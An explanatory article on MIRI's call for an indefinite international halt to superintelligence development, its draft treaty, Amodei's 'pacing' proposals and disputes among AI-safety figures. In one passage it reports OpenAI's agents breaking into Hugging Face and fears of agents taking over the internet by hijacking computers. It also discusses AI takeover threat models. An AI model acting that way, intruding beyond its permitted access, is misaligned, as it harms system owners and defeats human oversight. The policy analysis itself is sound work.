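- Critics must prove that alignment is intractable before a company has to stop, while people who want an international agreement must prove that governments can coordinate.
- People who are worried about AI should play down their concerns now so that they will have influence later.

The second is the most interesting because it is a charge of inconsistency. According to Bensinger, Anthropic is optimistic about a technical problem that nobody has solved but pessimistic about a political problem that governments have barely tried to solve. He noted that governments have often banned things much less dangerous than superintelligence.

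Alexander said none of this was true. He thought Amodei and Karnofsky had been open about the danger and simply didn't share MIRI's view that every other approach was hopeless. He also doubted that governments had ever banned anything as valuable and as far along as AI competently enough to suggest that a ban would work here. He thought every option was desperate, so he wanted people to pursue many of them at once, and he accused MIRI and some pause campaigners of trying to sabotage the others to force everyone into theirs. He worried that any support he gave them would go into attacking other safety advocates while Altman built AGI.

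Shlegeris thought both men were confused. He knew many of the researchers who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy and said Bensinger's description of them was a straw man that Bensinger should be ashamed of. But he called the first view a reasonable statement of a simple version of Anthropic's position, and thought it somewhat reasonable to accuse the company of the second. He believed Amodei sincerely put the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, and considered that estimate indefensible.

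If Shlegeris is right, Amodei's reassuring tone is mostly honest. Alexander added that Amodei seemed to see a high risk of something like permanent dictatorship, which would help explain why he doesn't sound like MIRI despite giving a 25% chance of disaster.

Shlegeris also rejected the charge of sabotage. He wrote that MIRI's staff attacked other approaches because they sincerely thought the approaches were bad or the people corrupt, not to leave everyone with only one option. He estimated that MIRI spent very little of its effort on such attacks and nearly all of it on warning people about misalignment and arguing for a pause, which he generally supported.

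Alexander had assumed that serious statements by several of MIRI's communications staff were in some sense official. After Yudkowsky told him they were not, he took back his claim about MIRI and narrowed his complaint to Bensinger, some other campaigners and perhaps Yudkowsky.

Bensinger apologised to Shlegeris. He said his post began as a quick reply to someone who wondered why he thought effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have helped with AI risk. He had then posted it separately without that context, mixed up different people's views, and sarcastically put his own criticisms into his summaries of what they believed. He accepted that many of the funder's staff were reasonable, but still thought his broader criticism was substantially correct.

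Bensinger conceded less to Alexander, whom he had answered before he saw Shlegeris's comments. He apologised for any confusion the wording of his three summaries had caused, and agreed that his remark about governments banning things was too glib if it suggested a ban on superintelligence would be easy. But on the charge of sabotage, he asked: "How are we doing that, exactly?" He couldn't see what damage his posts did to Anthropic's plans, or why a key researcher would give up on understanding AI systems because MIRI's staff thought all the labs were behaving atrociously. Amodei had called pessimism about alignment self-fulfilling in an essay that dismissed the chance of agreeing with China not to build superintelligence. Bensinger thought pessimism about China was more clearly self-fulfilling. He also asked why Amodei's criticism of MIRI counted as cooperation when MIRI staff's criticism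 of Amodei counted as betrayal.

The objection has some merit, because Alexander's charge depended on criticism damaging the other approaches, and he didn't explain in detail how it would. Bitter attacks might make people in the labs less willing to listen, and Alexander did worry that they could turn Amodei from a possible ally into an enemy. But that is a reason to criticize more politely, and Bensinger could have been more careful about whom he was describing without softening his view of Anthropic.

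Mowshowitz has since asked Amodei to answer directly a question Alexander had raised, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make AI safe. The first reason would no longer apply if China paused too. If the other two reasons are sufficient without it, he would reject MIRI's halt even if governments could enforce it.

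## How does the halt MIRI wants differ from the slowdown the companies propose?

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for slower progress but rejected a pause. The heads of several rival companies had already agreed with him about pacing, which means slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. People at MIRI had been calling for a halt for more than three years, and its staff had drafted a treaty to enforce one. Both proposals require governments to be able to see who is training powerful models and to intervene. They differ over what should stop, for how long, and what to do if China refuses.

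### What Soares asked governments to do

Soares listed the main parts of a halt in October 2023, in the post on MIRI's website where he gave every company's safety policy an F. He asked governments to take five steps:

- Limit the computing power that companies may use for training and, more generally, the abilities of their models.
- Bring AI chips together in central places and monitor them.
- Stop the development of better chips indefinitely.
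- Set up independent assessments of how dangerous each company is.
- Prepare a detailed plan for the moment when companies find that they can't safely go further.

He suggested that a panel of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, make the assessments. They would estimate the danger from each company without counting the value of what it makes. In theory, each company would then immediately pay a premium matching that risk to the people it was endangering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel found a 0.1% chance each year of killing all eight billion people and valued each life at $100,000. The premium would be 0.001 × 8 billion × $100,000, or $800 billion a year. No frontier lab could afford that, so the premiums alone might stop development.

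Soares left alignment research off the list because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. He preferred to invest in other routes, such as improving human intelligence or running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He also considered making companies show, before scaling, that they understood how their models worked, a test close to the one Hubinger hoped for that month. But he thought a regulator would struggle to manage this, and that it probably wasn't worth doing if it got in the way of a full halt.

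### A draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned several of these ideas into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles and lists precedents for each, mostly from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The team describes the treaty's numbers as best guesses and expects governments to change them.

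Scher and colleagues first compared a halt with other strategies governments could follow. Governments could license AI companies or replace the race with a single international project, but the team objects that regulators and international bodies don't know how to align an advanced AI either. Governments could give defenders early access to AI, but some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, are much easier to use than to defend against. One country could also race ahead while slowing its rivals, which the team considers more dangerous than a halt.

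The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into it:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| New model, 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve it in person and it uses only methods on an approved list |
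| New model, below 10<sup>22</sup> | Allowed without oversight |
| Further training of a model that existed before the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the top limit below the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

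The chip rules are meant to make these limits enforceable. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their top speed, they do roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so breaking the main limit with unmonitored chips would be very slow.

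Companies could still own their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would work on site, because the chips of 2025 could not be monitored securely from a distance. If inspectors could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off. Authorities would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them.

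### Why the treaty also restricts research

Computing limits would stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train models with fewer operations. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If a model takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations when the treaty begins, an equally capable model five years later would take 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>5</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is below the level at which anyone has to report it. Somebody with sixteen H100s could train it in three days. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

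The treaty would therefore ban or closely monitor research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover research on better AI chips and on ways to train AI across many small sites that inspectors might miss. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that was banned outright. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling.

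Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think governments could verify the ban because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview researchers and track where they worked, place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations, and offer asylum to people who reported violations. This is much more intrusive than watching data centres, and small groups working on new approaches with ordinary computers would be the hardest to find.

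### Who would enforce it, and for how long

The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council that could add members later. Both countries would have to agree to any lasting change, but the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a limit for thirty days in an urgent case. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members.

If a country or group were trying to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The attacking country would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Yudkowsky proposed similar enforcement in TIME in 2023, and the draft adds conditions on its use.

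The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They suggest governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed the methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse. Even then, development might resume in a single project under international monitoring. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment.

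The rule on surprise inspections looks weak. The council would have to approve each one unanimously, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other country's intelligence services or a whistleblower could still expose a violation, but the treaty is supposed to work between governments that don't trust each other.

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues let people keep running existing models because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the path to superintelligence. They wrote that if models became able to automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained them. Amodei says that AI began speeding up its own development across the industry in about the summer of 2026. By their reasoning, a treaty signed now would probably have to be stricter than the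 draft.

### What company staff and leaders proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the companies made a much smaller request in *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI development. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

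Amodei signed the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. One copy lists 1,171 names, and a later copy lists 1,386. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which early signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

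Mowshowitz stressed that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, without asking anyone to slow down now. They avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown" and did not spell out the danger of extinction. He thought this had let people with very different views sign. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation a "deadly race" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow it down. Ilya Sutskever wrote that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

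This request is close to the "off switch" that MIRI proposed in 2024 for governments that weren't ready for a halt. Both would prepare governments to restrain AI before they had decided whether to do so, and both would probably require tracking chips and verifying how people used them. But the employees did not say what should make a government act, and they asked for tools to control the speed of automated research, whereas MIRI wanted tools that could stop progress entirely.

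On 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

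He proposed three steps, which companies and governments didn't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since competition law makes some agreements between rivals difficult.
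3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and each side can verify what the other is doing.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

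Amodei also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026), neither he nor Altman had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on larger training runs. Amodei now wrote that researchers could have done little with the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world. Studying them to understand dangerous AI, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought today's models were a rich source of insight, and that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

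Altman quickly promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026) reported that he saw no need to wait for new laws or a competition-law exemption before starting. Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported Amodei, though Nadella warned against letting a handful of companies control AI.

Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw it as an American attempt to hold back China's AI development. Beijing had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead while slowing the race.

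### The second essay

In the second part, Amodei turned the plan into proposals for American legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes many of them and responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under Amodei's proposals, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, disclose serious incidents, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. A government agency could block a release or internal training if the danger to the public was unacceptable.

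The most unusual proposal would limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to help build future frontier models. Its researchers could keep training models and working with older ones during the wait, but each improvement in AI would take longer to speed up the next. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

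Mowshowitz reported that Amodei also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed the new rules. So the plan is more than self-regulation. Mowshowitz doubted that the safety assessments would constrain a company willing to game them. He also wrote that the companies had not given evaluators the full access they had promised, to protect their intellectual property.

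Amodei still ruled out a pause, but promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build AI safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believed this, or why Amodei would notice in time if he was wrong.

### Pause AI research, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project takes a position between Amodei's and MIRI's. Lifland welcomed the second essay but thought Amodei was implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. His group thinks that making the risk that small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

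The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach a deal. Lifland names MIRI's draft treaty as one example. If talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

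His group also estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay two milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the rule stayed in place throughout. The group thought Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research was continuing.

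These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They still suggest that the concrete measures would give Amodei much less than the year or two he hoped for. An even longer waiting period or limits agreed between companies could add more time.

### Comparing the proposals

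Scher and colleagues finished their draft eight months before the employees' letter, so it is not a reply to the companies. The table compares the draft with Amodei's two essays and the AI Futures Project's position.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Amodei | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Large training runs, research towards more capable general AI, and development of better AI chips | Nothing across the board. Companies take longer over safeguards, and wait before using a new model to improve the next | AI research and development at first, then whatever a deal covers |
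| Who decides? | The United States and China together | Companies and evaluators at first, then a government agency if new laws create one | The United States at first, then the countries in the deal |
| How long? | No limit, possibly decades | Ideally an extra year or two, with 60 to 90 days for each much more capable model | Many years |
| What ends it? | Proven alignment methods, expert agreement and controls on misuse | Safeguards that have caught up, in the evaluators' judgement | High confidence about how to build safe AI, or the failure of talks with China |
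| What if China refuses? | The plan doesn't work without China | American companies still slow down, but try to keep their lead | Resume as slowly as possible without losing |

The biggest practical difference is what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. The treaty would keep large training runs banned until governments agreed to allow them, while Amodei's plan would let a company continue unless an agency found the risk unacceptable. Soares raised the same question of which default to choose in 2023, though Amodei has moved some way towards him by accepting that a government should be able to stop a company.

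MIRI and Amodei also disagree about when extra time is useful. Amodei thinks it became valuable once models were advanced enough for researchers to learn from them. Scher and colleagues want the halt to start before anyone trains a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. They also argue that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce, since more chips spread around the world and governments may start building secret data centres. Amodei has a good point that a pause in 2023 would have been less useful, but the progress that made models worth studying has also made them more dangerous and harder to control by treaty.

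All of them need an estimate of the American lead. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If that is still roughly right, American companies could not take the extra year or two that Amodei wants without giving up their lead. He proposes to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips from China. This may help, but it also makes the cooperation in his third step harder to get. MIRI's treaty would avoid this conflict by giving China an equal say, and MIRI's staff accept that the United States would lose its technological lead.

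### Would a halt lead to war?

The treaty permits military strikes, and a strike can start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that strikes would come only after other measures had failed, and that a clear threat would discourage countries from breaking the rules. They point out that states already act this way over nuclear weapons. For example, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025.

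That precedent is limited, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If China or the United States broke the AI treaty, the other would have to threaten a nuclear power. Scher's team suggests some less violent options, such as devices that would let each country permanently shut down the other's AI chips, but leaves them out of the draft treaty to keep its measures minimal.

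MIRI replies that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so the world should compare the risk of a limited strike with the risk of extinction. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to accept the treaty and obey it, but one that didn't would see an attack on its data centres as ordinary aggression. Enforcement by force is therefore most dangerous against countries that don't already agree with MIRI about the threat.

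### Could a country cheat?

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find any site with about 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, a hidden group of 1,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about twelve days, and could do about thirty times that much in a year.

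The team set the limit well short of what it considered dangerous with the methods of 2025, so breaking it would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. A secret project would also have to recruit skilled people without any of them reporting it. But its chances would improve every time someone found a more efficient way to train models, so the treaty's protection against cheating depends heavily on the research ban, which inspectors would find hardest to check. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well the measures would work. They acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

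### Would progress be faster afterwards?

Karnofsky and Christiano warned in 2023 that chips and training methods could keep improving during a ban on large training runs, leaving developers to use the accumulated progress once the ban ended. The draft treaty doesn't address this objection directly, but it would remove much of its cause by also restricting research on training methods and chips. The council could also limit how many chips factories made each year. Soares had wanted to stop chip improvement as part of a wider halt meant to keep smarter-than-human AI out of reach for as long as possible.

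Some progress would still build up during the halt, because companies could buy more chips to run existing models and people might discover better methods in secret or by accident. This would be most dangerous if the treaty collapsed, since countries could start racing with the larger stock of chips. If the treaty instead ended as Scher and colleagues hope, a monitored international project would control how quickly development resumed.

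### What would people lose?

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he argues that delay harms people too. Scher and colleagues agree that the world would lose some benefits under a halt, and try to limit the loss by allowing existing models and specialised medical research. This would preserve many benefits, but probably not the cures Amodei expects if they depend on much more capable general AI.

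How much this matters depends on the risk. If careful companies can make the danger very small, many people could die waiting for cures during a halt of several decades, for little gain in safety. If superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody would have lived to receive the cures that a halt delays. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable by the standards people apply to nuclear power. That is a strong argument for delay, but it doesn't show that someone who accepts the 10% figure should want the delay to last decades. Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, and they want the option of a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

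They also admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They reply that without a treaty, one to ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom. This is a good reply to someone who expects companies to solve alignment. It is less relevant to MIRI's main fear, a misaligned superintelligence, which nobody would control.

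### Is a halt feasible?

Scher and colleagues agree with Amodei that governments weren't ready for a halt at the time of writing. They sketch a gradual route in which the United States and China would first promise not to launch AI cyberattacks on each other's essential services, then set up secure communication channels and warn each other about large training runs. The two countries would limit training later, after testing ways to verify the limits. A supporter of MIRI's treaty could support much of Amodei's third step as a beginning.

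Amodei's smaller request won over his competitors, which MIRI's had not. But the reactions in Washington and Beijing in September weaken the case that moderate requests persuade governments. Amodei had asked for a slowdown that let companies keep training and kept America ahead, and Trump still rejected it.

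## How has this stance placed MIRI among people who work on AI safety?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether companies should stop making AI more capable, and about whether working with those companies helps in the meantime. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, and two months later, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, he saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". MIRI's leaders are at least as alarmed, but they put their effort into persuading governments to shut down the kind of work that Christiano now helps oversee.

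At the end of 2026 the main positions were roughly these:

| Who | Should development stop? | Do they work with the companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the labs, such as Evan Hubinger | Some would welcome a worldwide halt or slowdown, but they carry on while there isn't one | Yes, as employees |
| METR | It measures the danger and has not made a halt its demand | Yes, it tests their models and reviews their claims |
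| AI Futures Project | Yes, the United States should pause AI research and then negotiate with China | It responds to their proposals and supports some of them |
| ControlAI | It wants a ban on superintelligence | It mostly lobbies lawmakers |
| PauseAI | Yes, worldwide | It campaigns against them |
| MIRI | Yes, worldwide and with no end date | Its staff argue with them and assess their policies, but don't want to help them build |

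METR contrasts most sharply with MIRI because it began with similar worries but chose to stay close to the companies, which lets it criticise them in detail. In the autumn it questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By late November, his *AI #196* listed METR as offering to help with pacing. Someone at MIRI could accept METR's finding about a current model and still think the company should not train the next one.

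PauseAI and ControlAI are closer to MIRI on policy but work differently. MIRI writes books, treaty drafts and technical papers, while PauseAI organises volunteers and protests. In March 2026 Holly Elmore, the founder of its American branch, spoke at the Stop the AI Race rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and described them as mostly earnest men with signs that few passers-by would have understood.

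### Money and people

MIRI's fundraising shows how far it has moved from other parts of the movement it helped to create. In the winter after the book came out, MIRI asked effective altruists for donations, and one requested a list of recent projects with their costs and results. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that MIRI doesn't publish exhaustive lists because it wants to be free to try unusual things that each have a small chance of working. He said MIRI was looking for donors who would pay for a range of experiments, most of which might fail, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less.

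Sabien admitted that most of the people reading were donors of the second kind. He said MIRI had asked them anyway for the sake of the few who might be interested, and because the two communities share so much history. The questioner replied that other organisations with changing projects still explain which ones succeeded. Speaking for himself rather than for MIRI, Sabien counted the book and the early theoretical work on how agents reason as clear successes. He thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

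This is a reasonable way to fund a small group with unpopular ideas, but it makes MIRI hard to compare with other groups. Donors who already trust MIRI's judgement have a reason to give, but those who want to assess that judgement get little help.

The personal ties are closer than one would guess from the funding. Hubinger went from a MIRI fellowship to Anthropic, and Matthew Gray disclosed in 2023 that he lived with someone who worked there. Scott Alexander tried to explain this closeness in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He wrote that readers' most common question to him about AI safety was why the movement didn't fight the AI companies. He began his answer by saying that people worried about safety, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, had helped start the best of those companies.

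MIRI's influence has also kept some people out of the labs. One machine-learning specialist who stayed away wrote that hundreds of others might easily have avoided AI companies for reasons that went back to MIRI, but suspected that the companies would have wanted to hire only ten or so of them. If so, the refusals have done the labs little harm.

### What other researchers said in 2023 and 2024

The best record of how safety researchers saw MIRI's side of the argument is *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The interviews were held between March 2023 and February 2024 with people who had a wide range of views. Seven of them accepted, at least to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. So MIRI's central fear was common among them, though the interviewer found more opposition to it than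 expected.

The interviewer also asked what mistakes the movement had made. Some people named an unhelpful campaign for a pause, extreme views that put people off, or too much reliance on theoretical argument, all of which could apply to MIRI. Others thought the movement had sped up the race by supporting the leading AI companies, as Bensinger also says. Another complaint was that the movement had ignored policy for too long. MIRI had come to much the same conclusion about itself by January 2024, when it put policy first.

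The interviewer approached several MIRI staff, but none was available to take part, which the interviewer called especially problematic because many of the interviewees criticised MIRI. The sample was not meant to be representative, and the counts show only how many people raised a point. MIRI announced its campaign for a halt near the end of the interviews and drafted its treaty almost two years later, so the complaints about a pause were probably aimed at the open letter of 2023 and the campaigns around it. The interviews are good evidence that many researchers found MIRI's style unhelpful, but poor evidence of what those researchers would think of the treaty.

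### Jacob Coxon resigns

In September 2026 the argument shifted from what governments should do to what employees of the AI companies should do. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives".

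He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". In later interviews he said that current models could not cause extinction and that he feared a system able to improve itself faster than people could supervise it.

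Anthropic could not easily dismiss Jacob Coxon as a disgruntled employee. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had worked there for four months and left before any of his shares vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that people inside were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

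Coxon quit Anthropic over his fears about AI. Hubinger publicly agreed with him, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but stayed at the company.

Coxon and Hubinger disagree less than it seems, because their jobs were different. Coxon had been helping to make models more capable, so if his departure affected Anthropic's research at all, it slowed that work. Hubinger works on aligning superintelligence, which he says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for. Someone could consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger was right to stay.

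Other departures followed. Mowshowitz reported in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan had resigned from Google DeepMind because he thought AI progress was already too fast. His team there had been working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. Mowshowitz also reported in *AI #189* that David Robinson had resigned and that OpenAI had fired three safety employees.

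### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander thought that too many people were drawing a general rule from cases like these. He called the rule SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, it is the idea that this is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Alexander gave it three parts, which all concern people or institutions that take alignment seriously:

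- A company must stop on its own, whether or not it expects the race to go on without it.
- Its employees should resign, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its rivals.
- A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on its own, even if it expects another country to carry on.

Alexander's objection assumes there are two ways to survive. Plan A is a worldwide pause. Plan C is whatever people would have to do without one, which for him mostly means careful companies using their lead to work on alignment. Plan A requires an alarmed public, informed politicians and technology for checking that others have stopped, while Plan C requires companies whose staff understand alignment and care about it. Alexander prefers Plan A but doesn't expect it to happen. He argues that if everyone who cares about alignment leaves these companies, Plan C will fall to the people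 who care least.

The strength of this argument depends heavily on how well Plan C would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a worldwide pause and that a pause always ends well. Suppose also that a wave of resignations would raise that chance to 12% but reduce Plan C's chance of success by a twentieth.

| | Plan C works 75% of the time | Plan C works 10% of the time |
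|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the resignations | 77.5% | 19.0% |
| Chance of survival with them | 74.7% | 20.4% |
| With them, if they don't harm Plan C at all | 78.0% | 20.8% |

The same resignations are a mistake if Plan C works 75% of the time, as an optimist thinks, but worthwhile if it works 10% of the time, as a pessimist thinks. Alexander is an optimist. He puts the overall chance of disaster at 25%, and told Oliver Habryka that a really good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90% of the time. He reached that figure by cutting his 25% chance of disaster to a little less than half, because the good version would be much better than what he actually expects.

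Habryka found this "extremely wild". He could not believe that one side would solve alignment with a six-to-twelve-month lead, and he objected to a few people betting everything on building "the machine gods". He also said a government should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign lab from building a superintelligence. Alexander answered that this would matter only in the unlikely case where the American government took alignment very seriously and China's did not.

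Mowshowitz was closer to the last row of the table. He agreed that Plan C would suffer if everybody who cared about alignment quit, and said Alexander's strongest point was his preference for keeping both plans alive. But he doubted that a few more people leaving would harm Plan C, and thought that a reasonable amount of quitting probably helped both plans. He also denied that the movement had agreed on SURA, writing that even a weak form of it was a minority position.

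Mowshowitz was harsher about the ethics. Alexander had compared working on frontier models with using them, since both add something to the companies' progress. The comparison appalled Mowshowitz, who saw it as the old excuse that if one person refuses to do something evil, someone else will. He accepted that someone might weigh the benefits and drawbacks and decide to do the work anyway, as long as they didn't pretend it was innocent.

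Some people do hold a position close to the one Alexander described. *a frontier ai company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company could put all its resources into safety work, study existing models and make deals with other companies for access to newer ones. It also argues that Anthropic could legally shut itself down because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may put a social purpose ahead of profit. But rivals might have little reason to share their best models with a company that had just called their work indefensible.

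### What MIRI's people ask of the companies

None of this came from MIRI, and its published position doesn't fit Alexander's definition well, most clearly where countries are concerned. MIRI's draft treaty depends on both the United States and China joining, and it sets out what members should do if somebody keeps racing. But MIRI has no plan for surviving a superintelligence that somebody builds anyway, because it doesn't believe such a plan exists.

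MIRI's staff come closer to Alexander's description when they talk about companies. In 2023 Soares judged that no scaling is responsible, which applies to one company as much as to all of them. But he also doubted that promises from a few companies would stop the rest, so he seems to think a company that stopped alone would be behaving better without making the world safe. By 2026 he wasn't sure whether a company could be right to stay in the race, but he wanted any that did to do everything it could to change the situation.

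Bensinger's demand for an extraordinary justification is stricter, but it leaves a company a small chance of justifying its decision to continue. Neither man thinks Anthropic has done so. In TIME, Yudkowsky asked governments to stop every company, rather than asking careful companies to quit while the others continued.

There is much less evidence that any of the three wants every safety researcher to resign. Soares has urged people who worry about AI to show more courage in saying so. A reader who replied to him, in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, agreed but wanted to go much further by morally condemning the AI industry's leaders, employees, funders and lobbyists. Another forum user thought "evil" was a useless word for lab employees, and said that working at a lab takes less of a moral failure than working at a tobacco company, even though it could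 do far more harm. That user wanted to reserve condemnation for particular acts, such as companies going back on commitments.

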